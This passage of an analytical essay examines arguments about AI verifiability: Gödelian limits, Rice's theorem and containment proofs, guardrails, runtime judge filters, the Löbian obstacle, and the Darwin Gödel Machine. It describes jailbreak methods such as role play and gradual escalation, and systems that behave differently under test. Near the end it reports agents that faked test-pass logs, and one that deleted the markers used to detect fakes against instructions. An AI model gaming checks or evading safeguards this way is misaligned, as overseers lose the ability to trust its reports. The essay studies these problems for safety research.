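*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) uses the same idea against Penrose. If the human brain has a finite description, it may be possible to construct a mathematical statement that amounts to "Penrose will never affirm this statement". Penrose could not affirm it without contradicting himself, but another person or an AI program easily could.

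The theorem covers any system that a program can define. If a program can define a person's reasoning, an accurate person whom others trust would also lack "human-level reasoning". The definition requires one reasoner to solve everything that any human can provably solve, including problems about that reasoner. Someone who denies that a program can define human reasoning could reject this conclusion, but would need an argument for that denial other than the theorem.

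Real people don't meet the theorem's conditions because they make mistakes. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* asks why Penrose may assume that a machine never errs when no human mathematician, and perhaps not even the whole mathematical community, has met that standard. It also asks how anyone could know that a machine never errs.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and prone to error. They say they are arguing only that every accurate, trusted system fails on some instances that humans can solve, not that humans are strictly superior. This defends the theorem adequately, but it gives no reason to think that AI falls short of a standard that people meet, since an accurate, trusted person might fall short in the same way. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), another paper on the theoretical limits of AI, concludes that AI systems will be limited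 "in ways similar to humans" in the scientific truths they can prove.

### One failure and general ability

Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition with an analogy to chess. A supposedly human-level system that struggled with positions most players could solve would arguably lack some part of human ability. But a chess position doesn't change with the player, whereas what Q does depends on A's answer. Q makes either definite answer false, so A's failure to answer is not evidence that it lacks an insight.

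A could even return "don't know" and add the explanation "Q halts if all my definite answers are correct." Q would still halt, and readers would learn what people who trust A can prove. The paper's definition would still count this as a failure, because A did not return "halts". An opponent could rewrite Q so that it also loops when A adds this explanation, and an accurate A would then have to omit it.

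The authors accept that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They think worst-case limits are worth knowing, as Gödel's and Turing's were, especially when companies are investing so much in reliable human-level AI. They also suggest, more speculatively, that once AI systems are general-purpose, programs that call the system judging them may not be implausible.

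Such calls may well become common, but the contradiction arises only if a program gets the system's verdict about that same program and then does the opposite. There is little reason for ordinary software to do this, although an opponent might write a program that does it deliberately, as with the password program.

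## The argument that advanced AI cannot be verified safe

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem limits what an accurate AI system can establish about other programs. Another argument uses similar mathematics to limit what people can establish about an AI system:

1. A general AI system can compute anything that any computer can compute.
2. Whether a system is safe depends on what it does, so safety is a semantic property.
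3. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.
4. Therefore nobody can certify that an advanced AI system is safe.

Some people add that nobody should build one.

The step from 3 to 4 is invalid as it stands, because proving something about one program, such as the seL4 kernel, does not require a method that works for all programs. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is different has to explain why. Proponents have pointed to its ability to act on the world, the complexity of its inputs and outputs, and its ability to rewrite itself.

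### A machine that can run any program and act on the world

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input, acts on the world according to the result, and can simulate any other program. To contain R, a control strategy must stop it from acting when its action would harm humans and let it act otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a function, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines whether running R on D would harm humans.

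The proof that no such function exists uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anybody, and then performs a harmful action. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a program that computed Harm could decide halting.

HaltHarm is a single fixed program whose input varies. The result is slightly stronger than the usual appeal to Rice's theorem because it shows that even for one program, there may be no general way to predict which inputs lead to harm. But an engineer usually wants to know whether a program is safe on every input, and HaltHarm is not, since anyone can give it a T that halts.

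Besides premise 1, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues needs the assumption that R's language contains an operation that harms humans, and that R can perform it after any computation. The ability to run any program doesn't imply this. Suppose a computer controls a heater, and a separate switch cuts the power whenever the room reaches 25 degrees. The computer can run any program, but if the switch works, no program can use the heater to warm the room beyond 25 degrees. A useful AI system will probably have far more ways to act than a heater control, so limiting what it can do will be harder. How much harder depends on the design, and computability theory doesn't answer that question.

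The definition of containment also requires the strategy to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A gate that blocks whatever it cannot approve would fail this definition, even if it never let anything harmful through. Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They expect that people deciding whether a machine is harmful will have to accept some error rate, which may be arbitrarily small but not zero.

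In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that people should never let an AI out of its confinement. In 2017 he introduced "unverifiability" as a broad, informal term for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

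Much depends on what "fully" means. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. Losing predictability need not mean losing adherence to safety requirements. The programmers of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can make sure that every move is legal by having the program choose from a list of legal moves.

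### Prompts and actions that are too complex

Two recent versions of the argument use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

Gregory Chaitin used this measure to prove a form of Gödel's first theorem. For every sound formal system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove that any particular text has complexity greater than n. If it could do so for arbitrarily large n, we could write a program that searches the system's proofs for the first one showing that some text x has complexity greater than n, then outputs x. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. For large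 n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, so the complexity of x is not greater than n. The system has then proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies this reasoning to guardrails, the filters that decide which prompts a language model may answer. He concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. However, his proof shows that a different kind of truth is unprovable: "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". That statement is about the prompt's complexity, not whether it breaks the rules, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing its complexity. The proof even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no harmful ones through, and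 Chaitin's theorem would still hold.

The attacks that Vassilev lists are better evidence that guardrails are weak. They include harmful requests disguised as poetry or role play, and conversations that escalate gradually by referring back to the model's own replies. He cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. His advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the filters makes sense whether or not the theorem supports his conclusion.

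*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a similar claim about an AI system's individual decisions. A record x contains the input, the output and the policy the output should satisfy. For a car, these could be sensor readings, a manoeuvre and a rule about stopping distances. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the Kolmogorov complexity of x is greater than n". He infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given level of complexity.

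The inference fails because the theorem rules out proving the two claims together, and the claim about complexity is the part that cannot be proved. Suppose a car must be able to stop with at least 5 metres to spare, and the record contains the two relevant distances and a million digits of random sensor noise. A program can subtract one distance from the other and ignore the noise. If a program can check whether any given record complies with a policy, then a system with basic arithmetic can prove compliance for every record that does, by writing out the calculation. For such policies, there is no level of complexity above which compliance becomes unprovable. Other policies may have compliant records that a verifier cannot certify, but Hasan's theorem does not show this.

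Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each decision. This is a good way to avoid searching for proofs, but it would not help if his inference were right. He defines verification as the existence of a proof that the checker accepts, so if a record had no such proof, nobody could attach one.

### Checking a system that does not change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contains the most ambitious version of the argument. It covers a fixed system, then one that modifies itself, and finally one that people can only test.

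For fixed systems, he concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A complete verifier approves every safe system, and a tractable one runs in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. He assumes that the AI can compute anything computable and that safety is a semantic property. For systems with unlimited inputs, the result follows from Rice's theorem. He adds that any formal system rich enough to describe such an AI contains Peano arithmetic, so some true statements about safety cannot be proved in it.

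Real hardware is finite, and for that case he uses a result from 1950, when Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is a standard language for describing objects and the relations between them. The proof represents a machine's run as a finite grid of times and memory cells. For each machine, it constructs a statement that is true of some finite grid exactly when the machine halts. So no program can decide, for every safety requirement expressible in first-order logic, whether the requirement holds on all finite hardware.

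Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed piece of hardware. But if the requirement can be written in a sufficiently expressive logic, the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect that some of those problems have no fast solution. He compares the situation to chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many for any computer to examine.

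These results rule out a universal verifier, but not a proof about a particular AI system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single method can decide every statement about all finite hardware, but an individual statement of this kind can be easy to prove, just as Turing's shrinking quantities can prove that a loop ends from any starting point. The worst-case result has a similar limit. A proof can show that a chess program plays only legal moves even though nobody can examine every position.

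Gumbau Mezquita's three-way conflict explains why tools such as Astrée have to give up completeness, but it does not show that verification without completeness is too limited for AI.

### Systems that modify themselves

A certificate for today's version of a system may not apply to tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule, Φ, that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. His theorem about a safety property P has these hypotheses:

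- a program can compute Φ, and Φ always produces a next version;
- if two programs behave alike, so do their next versions;
- a program that never returns anything lacks P, and its next version lacks P too;
- at least one program has P but loses it in its next version.

The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the modification preserves the program's status, meaning that both versions have P or both lack it. By the second hypothesis, preserving status is a semantic property. The program that never returns anything has this property and the program in the last hypothesis does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

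This proof is correct, but the corollary Gumbau Mezquita draws from it is not. According to the corollary, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will have P, even when we know the current version has it. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he calls such a system narrow.

His own example is a counterexample. P is the property of returning a value on every input, and Φ produces a version that handles input 0 as before but returns nothing on any other input, so the next version never has P. If we know that the current version has P, an algorithm that only prints "P will be lost" is always right.

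The theorem still holds in this example because it also covers programs whose present status is unknown. Programs that have P lose it and the rest still lack it, so a program's status will change only if it has P now. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a program has P, but the corollary assumes that we already know.

The corollary does hold for some other modifications. Let P be "returns 0 on input 0", and let each new version treat input n as the old version treated n + 1. For any program p, we can write a program that returns 0 on input 0 and, on every other input, runs p first and returns 0 if p stops. This program has P now, and it will keep P if and only if p halts. So for some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can predict the effects on every program, even among programs known to be safe. The corollary needs a further hypothesis that restricts it to rules of this kind.

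Even under the corrected corollary, a system could keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. If every new version must send its outputs through the same verified filter, the system can change its behaviour indefinitely without losing the property that the filter enforces. The theorem does not apply because no safe program ever becomes unsafe under this rule. Milawa's verified series of proof checkers is a similar case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid his theorem, but notes that this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

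His use of "narrow" also covers more systems than the word suggests. An AI model whose parameters never change computes the same function for as long as it runs, so it counts as narrow however capable it is. Even if such a model could do the work of a whole research laboratory, the result about self-modification would not rule out a lasting certificate for it.

He adds that checking takes time, so a system that switches to its new version immediately acts for a while without a certificate. People can avoid this gap because the new version exists as text before anyone runs it. They can keep the old version running, or stop the system, until the check is finished, though a developer in a hurry may not want to wait.

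### Tests that a system can pass while being unsafe

Most evidence about current AI systems comes from testing. Gumbau Mezquita defines a bounded verification scheme as one that observes a system on finitely many inputs at each stage and bases its verdict only on the system's behaviour on those inputs. Such a scheme is faithful if it approves every system whose observed behaviour is entirely correct.

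For every faithful scheme, he constructs a series of unsafe systems that pass at each stage. Each system behaves correctly on the inputs in the current test and incorrectly on all others. The construction assumes that there are infinitely many possible inputs and that the choice of tests is fixed in advance, so that the systems' builder can use that choice.

The result covers only checkers that sample behaviour. Someone who read the code of one of these systems would see that it treats the test inputs differently from the rest. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only part of a system's behaviour. This is true of tests, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

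Examiners can also make the construction harder by choosing their tests at random after the system is finished. If a system fails on 1 per cent of the inputs it will receive in use, and the tests are a random sample of those inputs, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests. But to be equally confident that a system fails on fewer than one input in a million, examiners would need about three million tests without a failure. No number of tests is enough if the system can tell a test from real use and behave differently.

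The result therefore matters more for current AI than its narrow assumptions suggest. Engineers can read every parameter of a large neural network, but they do not yet know how to derive a general guarantee about its behaviour from them. They therefore depend heavily on sampled behaviour, to which the result applies.

### Building only what people can verify

Engineers can respond to Rice's theorem by building only systems they can verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They argue that engineers should build alignment into a system instead of checking for it at the end. If engineers start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they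 can construct infinitely many systems that also have it.

A program called a judge represents the desired property. It takes the AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network without loops performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. In principle, people could run it on every possible input and give each result to the judge, but even a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to test in practice.

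Their less demanding method is to run the judge while the AI is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default output that the judge is known to accept, so the combined system never releases an output that the judge would reject. The proof requires that the neural network always finishes, but it assumes almost nothing else about the network, which can be any size and hard to understand. The method takes extra computing time and makes the system less useful whenever the default replaces a better answer.

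An AI agent runs a model in a loop, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore propose forcing every agent to reach a final state, for example by stopping it after a fixed number of steps. They say this makes questions about the agent decidable, but they don't claim it makes the agent aligned. Many safety requirements, however, can be met without the whole agent stopping, as long as each step finishes and the judge approves each action before it takes effect. Stopping also gives little protection by itself, since an agent may do damage in its first step.

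Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt still leaves a verification problem, because no program can verify all such machines and even one of them may take too long to check. This is a good objection to exhaustive checking, but it does not affect the filter, because nobody has to verify the network behind it.

The filter shifts the difficulty to defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues concede is the main obstacle in practice. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. For example, an agent could order the ingredients of a poison from several shops, and each order might look innocent. To detect the plan, the judge would need the agent's history and some understanding of how the orders fit together.

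Larger proposals try to supply that understanding. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of designs they call guaranteed safe AI. Each design has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in 2023 that AI systems could write programs together with proofs that the programs meet human requirements. As with proof-carrying code, people would run only programs whose proofs pass a simple checker, so they would not have to trust the AI that found the proofs.

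One rejoinder is that such designs give up generality. Alfonseca and colleagues hold that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. In their view, a superintelligence must be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The language is not the obstacle, since the developers of seL4 used C, which is also general-purpose. But the restrictions do have costs, and Gumbau Mezquita lists several:

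- a monitor that understands only a limited language prevents the AI from taking decisions which that language cannot express;
- an AI that must prove its actions safe cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long;
- an AI that plans only a few steps ahead cannot take account of long-term consequences;
- an AI cut off from networks and machinery can do little in the world.

Using only AI systems that engineers can verify would mean giving up some of the work people want from AI, and no theorem determines how much. Programs with complete proofs, such as seL4, are tiny compared with most software, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for a general AI system. On present evidence, the loss would be severe, though it could shrink if AI systems become good at writing proofs.

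The other rejoinder concerns the specification, which better proof-writing alone cannot repair.

 

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols rather than the world, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model behind it. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail to prove what a given molecule will do in a human body. The model used to verify an operating-system kernel leaves out mostly hardware faults, but a model used to verify a requirement such as "never harm humans" would leave out most of medicine, economics and politics.

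This difficulty would remain even if a program could settle every mathematical question, so it does not come from incompleteness. It does not rule out narrower guarantees. For example, engineers may be able to prove that a system sends data only to approved addresses, even though they cannot prove that the data is harmless.

### From "nobody can certify it" to "nobody should build it"

People who want to prohibit advanced AI on these grounds usually add an argument about irreversible harm. Engineers made aircraft and power stations safer by studying their failures. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. On this view, people need a guarantee of safety before they run such a system, and since no guarantee is possible, they should never build it.

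Undecidability is not enough to support this argument, because Rice's theorem applies to word processors as much as to AI. Nobody demands proof that a word processor will never do anything harmful, and regulators approve medicines and aircraft on evidence much weaker than proof. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how much risk is acceptable. If people must accept a small but positive error rate, as Alfonseca and colleagues say, they still have to decide how small it should be.

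Mathematics does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who counts only expected deaths might accept this risk for a technology that would save far more lives, but someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths alone, because it also prevents all future generations, might refuse. Only someone who accepts no risk can conclude from the lack of a safety proof alone that advanced AI should not be built, and that person would also have to reject most existing technology.

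A stronger argument for prohibition is that no available evidence shows that the risk is low enough. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by running dangerous systems and counting the outcomes, and even millions of successful tests would be little evidence of safety if a system behaves differently when it is not being tested. But this argument does not depend on Rice's theorem, and it would be just as strong if verification were possible but nobody had yet managed it. It supports holding a system back until better evidence exists. A permanent ban would require showing that such evidence can never exist, and the theorems about universal verifiers do not show that.

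A prohibition also has to be better than the alternatives, and people who agree about the mathematics disagree about the alternatives. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes researchers who hold that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and recommend a varied ecosystem of competing AI systems that balance and correct one another. That policy rests on the assumption that the systems will not all fail in the same way and will not work together against people. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that people may be unable to predict the actions of systems more intelligent than themselves. If so, they argue, the field has to rethink how AI safety relates to politics.

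Finally, regulators would need to recognise which systems a ban covers. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem applies to superintelligence too, so no program can decide, for every program, whether that program is superintelligent. If this kind of undecidability stopped people from judging whether a particular system is safe, it would also stop regulators from judging whether the ban covers that system. People can still examine a particular system for either purpose.

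## Whether an agent can trust itself and its successors

An AI system that rewrites its own code has to judge the version that will replace it. It needs grounds to expect that this successor will reason correctly and keep the same goal. Löb's theorem is an obstacle if the system requires a proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

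Suppose a parent agent reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G, such as keeping a reactor cool. It takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G". The parent is considering building a faster child with the same goal, the same system and the same rule. Assume that doing nothing is always safe. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The child will do b only if T proves "if the child does b, then G".
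2. If T proves "if the child does b, then G", then that statement is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the child does, G.

Step 2 is an instance of the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T already proves "if the child does b, then G". The parent would therefore have to work out for itself that each action the child might take is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable child. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors because it cannot predict their actions in detail. They call this "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

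The parent can still check any proof the child has already written. A reply in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* therefore describes the obstacle as a problem about criteria for action, in which an agent has trouble evaluating an action whose consequences depend on future deductions at least as powerful as its own.

One repair is to give the parent a stronger system than the child. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus every instance of "if Tₙ proves A, then A". A parent that reasons in T₅ can carry out step 2 for a child that reasons in T₄, and that child can approve a grandchild that reasons in T₃. The line ends at T₀, because an agent that reasons in T₀ cannot approve another agent that reasons in T₀. A line that starts with T₁₀₀ therefore ends after 100 replacements. Combining all the Tₙ into one system only postpones the end, since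 a parent that reasons in the combined system still has to pick a particular n for its child. Each generation also reasons in a weaker system than its parent, whereas self-improvement is supposed to produce stronger systems.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that if a design requires something no consistent agent can have, the requirement is too strong and the design needs changing. They did not conclude that self-improving AI is impossible.

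The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. One of them, for example, has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, which leads to the inconsistency that Chalmers derived for a reasoner certain of its own consistency. These logics are consistent without self-referential sentences, so the result does not affect their ordinary uses. Limited memory does not remove the obstacle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

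### Ways to keep the proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach lets every generation use the same system. It extends Peano arithmetic with a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. For each statement A(κ), it also adds the axiom that if κ is above zero and the system proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that its action will keep the reactor cool for the next κ steps. A parent can now justify building a child with the same rule:

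- If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove.
- If κ is above zero, the parent first proves directly that the reactor stays cool during the one step it takes to build the child. The child then acts only on a proof that the reactor will stay cool for κ steps. By the axiom, it will stay cool for at least κ − 1 steps, which makes κ in total.

The child can approve a successor in the same way, and so on without end. Löb's theorem does not block this because the system cannot prove that κ is above zero. However, the agents never prove that the reactor will stay cool forever, although an outside observer can see that the argument works for every value of κ. The method also requires a goal that can be divided into steps. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes related agents that can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic properties of their environment.

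Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also showed that there can be an endless sequence of different systems, each able to prove the next trustworthy, without their strength falling below a fixed minimum. For example, let system n be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then system n + 1 is consistent". If set theory is consistent, a calculation confirms for any particular n that it codes no such proof, so system n proves that system n + 1 is consistent, even though none of the systems can rule out that some later number codes a contradiction. Consistency is enough for goals of the form "at every step, this checkable condition holds", because a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves no false statement of that form.

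In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) calls the two constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". He prefers to weaken what the agent has to establish. His systems include a predicate for statements that a reasoner has warrant to assert. They can prove that all their theorems are assertible, but they have no general rule that whatever is assertible is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. An agent that acts on such a warrant acts without a proof that its action will succeed.

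This is enough when one agent has to accept another's judgement about a single action. Self-modification requires more, because the original agent has to endorse every judgement its successor might ever make. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the original agent still decides on each action. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean that it is not allowed to change some parts of its code. The pair can then act only as fast as the original agent can approve each action.

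*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes a simpler solution. Any agent that uses T must already believe, outside T, that T is sound, so it can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. This justifies accepting a proof once the agent receives it. But if a parent uses the belief as a premise when it approves a child, it is reasoning in a stronger system, T plus reflection. A child that holds the same outside belief also reasons in that stronger system, so the parent again has no proof that the child's system is sound.

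Unlimited trust in one's successors would in any case be a mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually, and takes any action it can prove will achieve this. If it trusted its successors completely, it could leave the button to tomorrow's version, because that version would either press it or leave it to a later one that would. Every later version could do the same, and the button would never be pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

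### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a reasoner can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability strictly between two fractions, it is certain that its probability for that sentence lies between them.

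A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences can face a sentence S that amounts to "my probability for S is below one half". Its probability for S can't be below one half, because it would then be certain of that fact and therefore certain of S. The probability can't be above one half either, because the reasoner would then be certain that S was false. So the probability must be exactly one half. The reasoner knows its probability for S to any desired precision but is undecided about whether it is just below one half. This small uncertainty prevents a contradiction. However, nobody can run such a reasoner on a computer, and the proof that one exists gives no method for building one.

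In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues presented a way to assign probabilities to logical sentences, which a computer could in principle run. *Logical Induction* treats these probabilities as market prices. A contract on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems from a consistent set of axioms. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

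Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every computable function f, the probability any logical inductor assigns on day n to "Γ has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. This result about Γ's bounded consistency holds even when f grows too fast for anyone to write out a proof of the statement in the time available. Otherwise, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying contracts on these statements, which always turn out to be true. But if Γ neither proves nor refutes its own full consistency, the probability assigned to full consistency settles strictly between 0 and 1.

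Their theorem on self-trust concerns what the inductor expects to believe later. Let Aₙ be a sentence and pₙ a probability, both of which a program can compute efficiently from n, and let f(n) be a later day. Let J be 1 if the inductor's probability for Aₙ on day f(n) will be clearly above pₙ, and 0 if it will not be above pₙ, with a narrow sliding scale in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectations on day n, and count Aₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

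Eₙ(Aₙ × J) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(J),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. If the inductor supposes that it will later give Aₙ a probability above 0.9, for example, it already gives Aₙ a probability of at least about 0.9 on that supposition. The exception is when it considers the supposition itself extremely unlikely, in which case the inequality has almost no force.

The inductor therefore trusts its later beliefs without having seen the reasoning behind them, which a parent that relies on proofs in T cannot do. However, the guarantees hold only in the limit and set no date by which the errors must be small, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The first theorem is about the axioms Γ, so it does not show that the inductor's own program has no faults. The self-trust theorem covers only the same inductor on a later day, so a parent considering building a different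 program first needs evidence that the program is a logical inductor.

### Trusting one's later decisions

An agent needs to trust its successor's actions as well as its beliefs. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes this as a special case of the question of when one intelligence can trust another. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance. They ask when this holds for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

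Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. If the agent chooses its whole plan at once, the result is almost trivial. As long as only outward behaviour affects the outcome, any plan that involves self-modification is worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it. But such an agent has already planned every action, so it has no later decisions to trust.

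Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would have reason to modify itself into an agent that plans both choices together. To exclude such cases and prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, they assume that:

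- each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications;
- the modification is worth exactly as much as the same outward behaviour without it;
- fixing one response in the best way does not change which other response is best;
- the agent knows the rule by which it will choose, though not which action the rule will select;
- the agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best action available.

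The proof shows that the agent gains nothing by forcing its future choice. A forced action can do no better than the best available one, and the agent expects its free choice to do at least that well.

The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that overestimates how well it will act would also satisfy the assumption, so it could leave its own faults uncorrected. The theorem shows that an agent has no incentive to change itself, which is desirable only if the agent was designed well.

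*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its future choice by up to ε. No self-modification can then look better than the best alternative by more than ε. The temptation to self-modify disappears only if ε shrinks to zero for all the available modifications together as the agent learns. It is not known whether a realistic learning agent can achieve this. Demski and colleagues also found that logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory, partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an agent could be bound by commitments based on those beliefs even if they make no sense.

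### Accepting changes on proof or on test results

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after its internal proof searcher has proved that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for something better. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it should maximise.

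The requirement excludes improvements that are real but unprovable, as Schmidhuber acknowledged. Changes to the proof searcher also raise the Löbian obstacle. To justify replacing its searcher, the machine has to show that its successor will do at least as well, but the successor will make further changes whenever its own searcher finds a proof. A direct argument would therefore assume that whatever the successor proves is true. The machine can sometimes avoid this assumption, for example by proving that a faster searcher accepts only what the old one would have accepted, as Milawa does.

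The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune presented in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The system then repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
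2. That agent's failures on a coding benchmark serve as the basis for a proposed improvement, which the agent makes to its own code.
3. The system tests the modified agent on the benchmark.
4. If the modified agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker agents matters because some of them lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or without agents that improve their own ability to make changes, did worse. The successful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. The language model stayed the same, so these gains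 came from the code around it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some agents cheated by writing fake logs of passing tests they had never run. The logs became part of the text the model was working from, so the agent went on as if its code had passed. The researchers tried to use the system to fix this by scoring agents on how rarely they faked tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fakes, despite instructions not to change them. The researchers noticed because they kept a record of every change and ran the agents in isolation.

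A Gödel machine with the wrong utility function can also optimise the wrong thing, so proof does not protect against a badly chosen goal. Proof does rule out changes that score well only by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine found improvements that nobody knows how to prove, but each new version is only as trustworthy as the benchmark used to test it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a result in which a system's true performance falls while it follows a substitute measure, even though it never modifies its goals.

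### Checks that nothing checks

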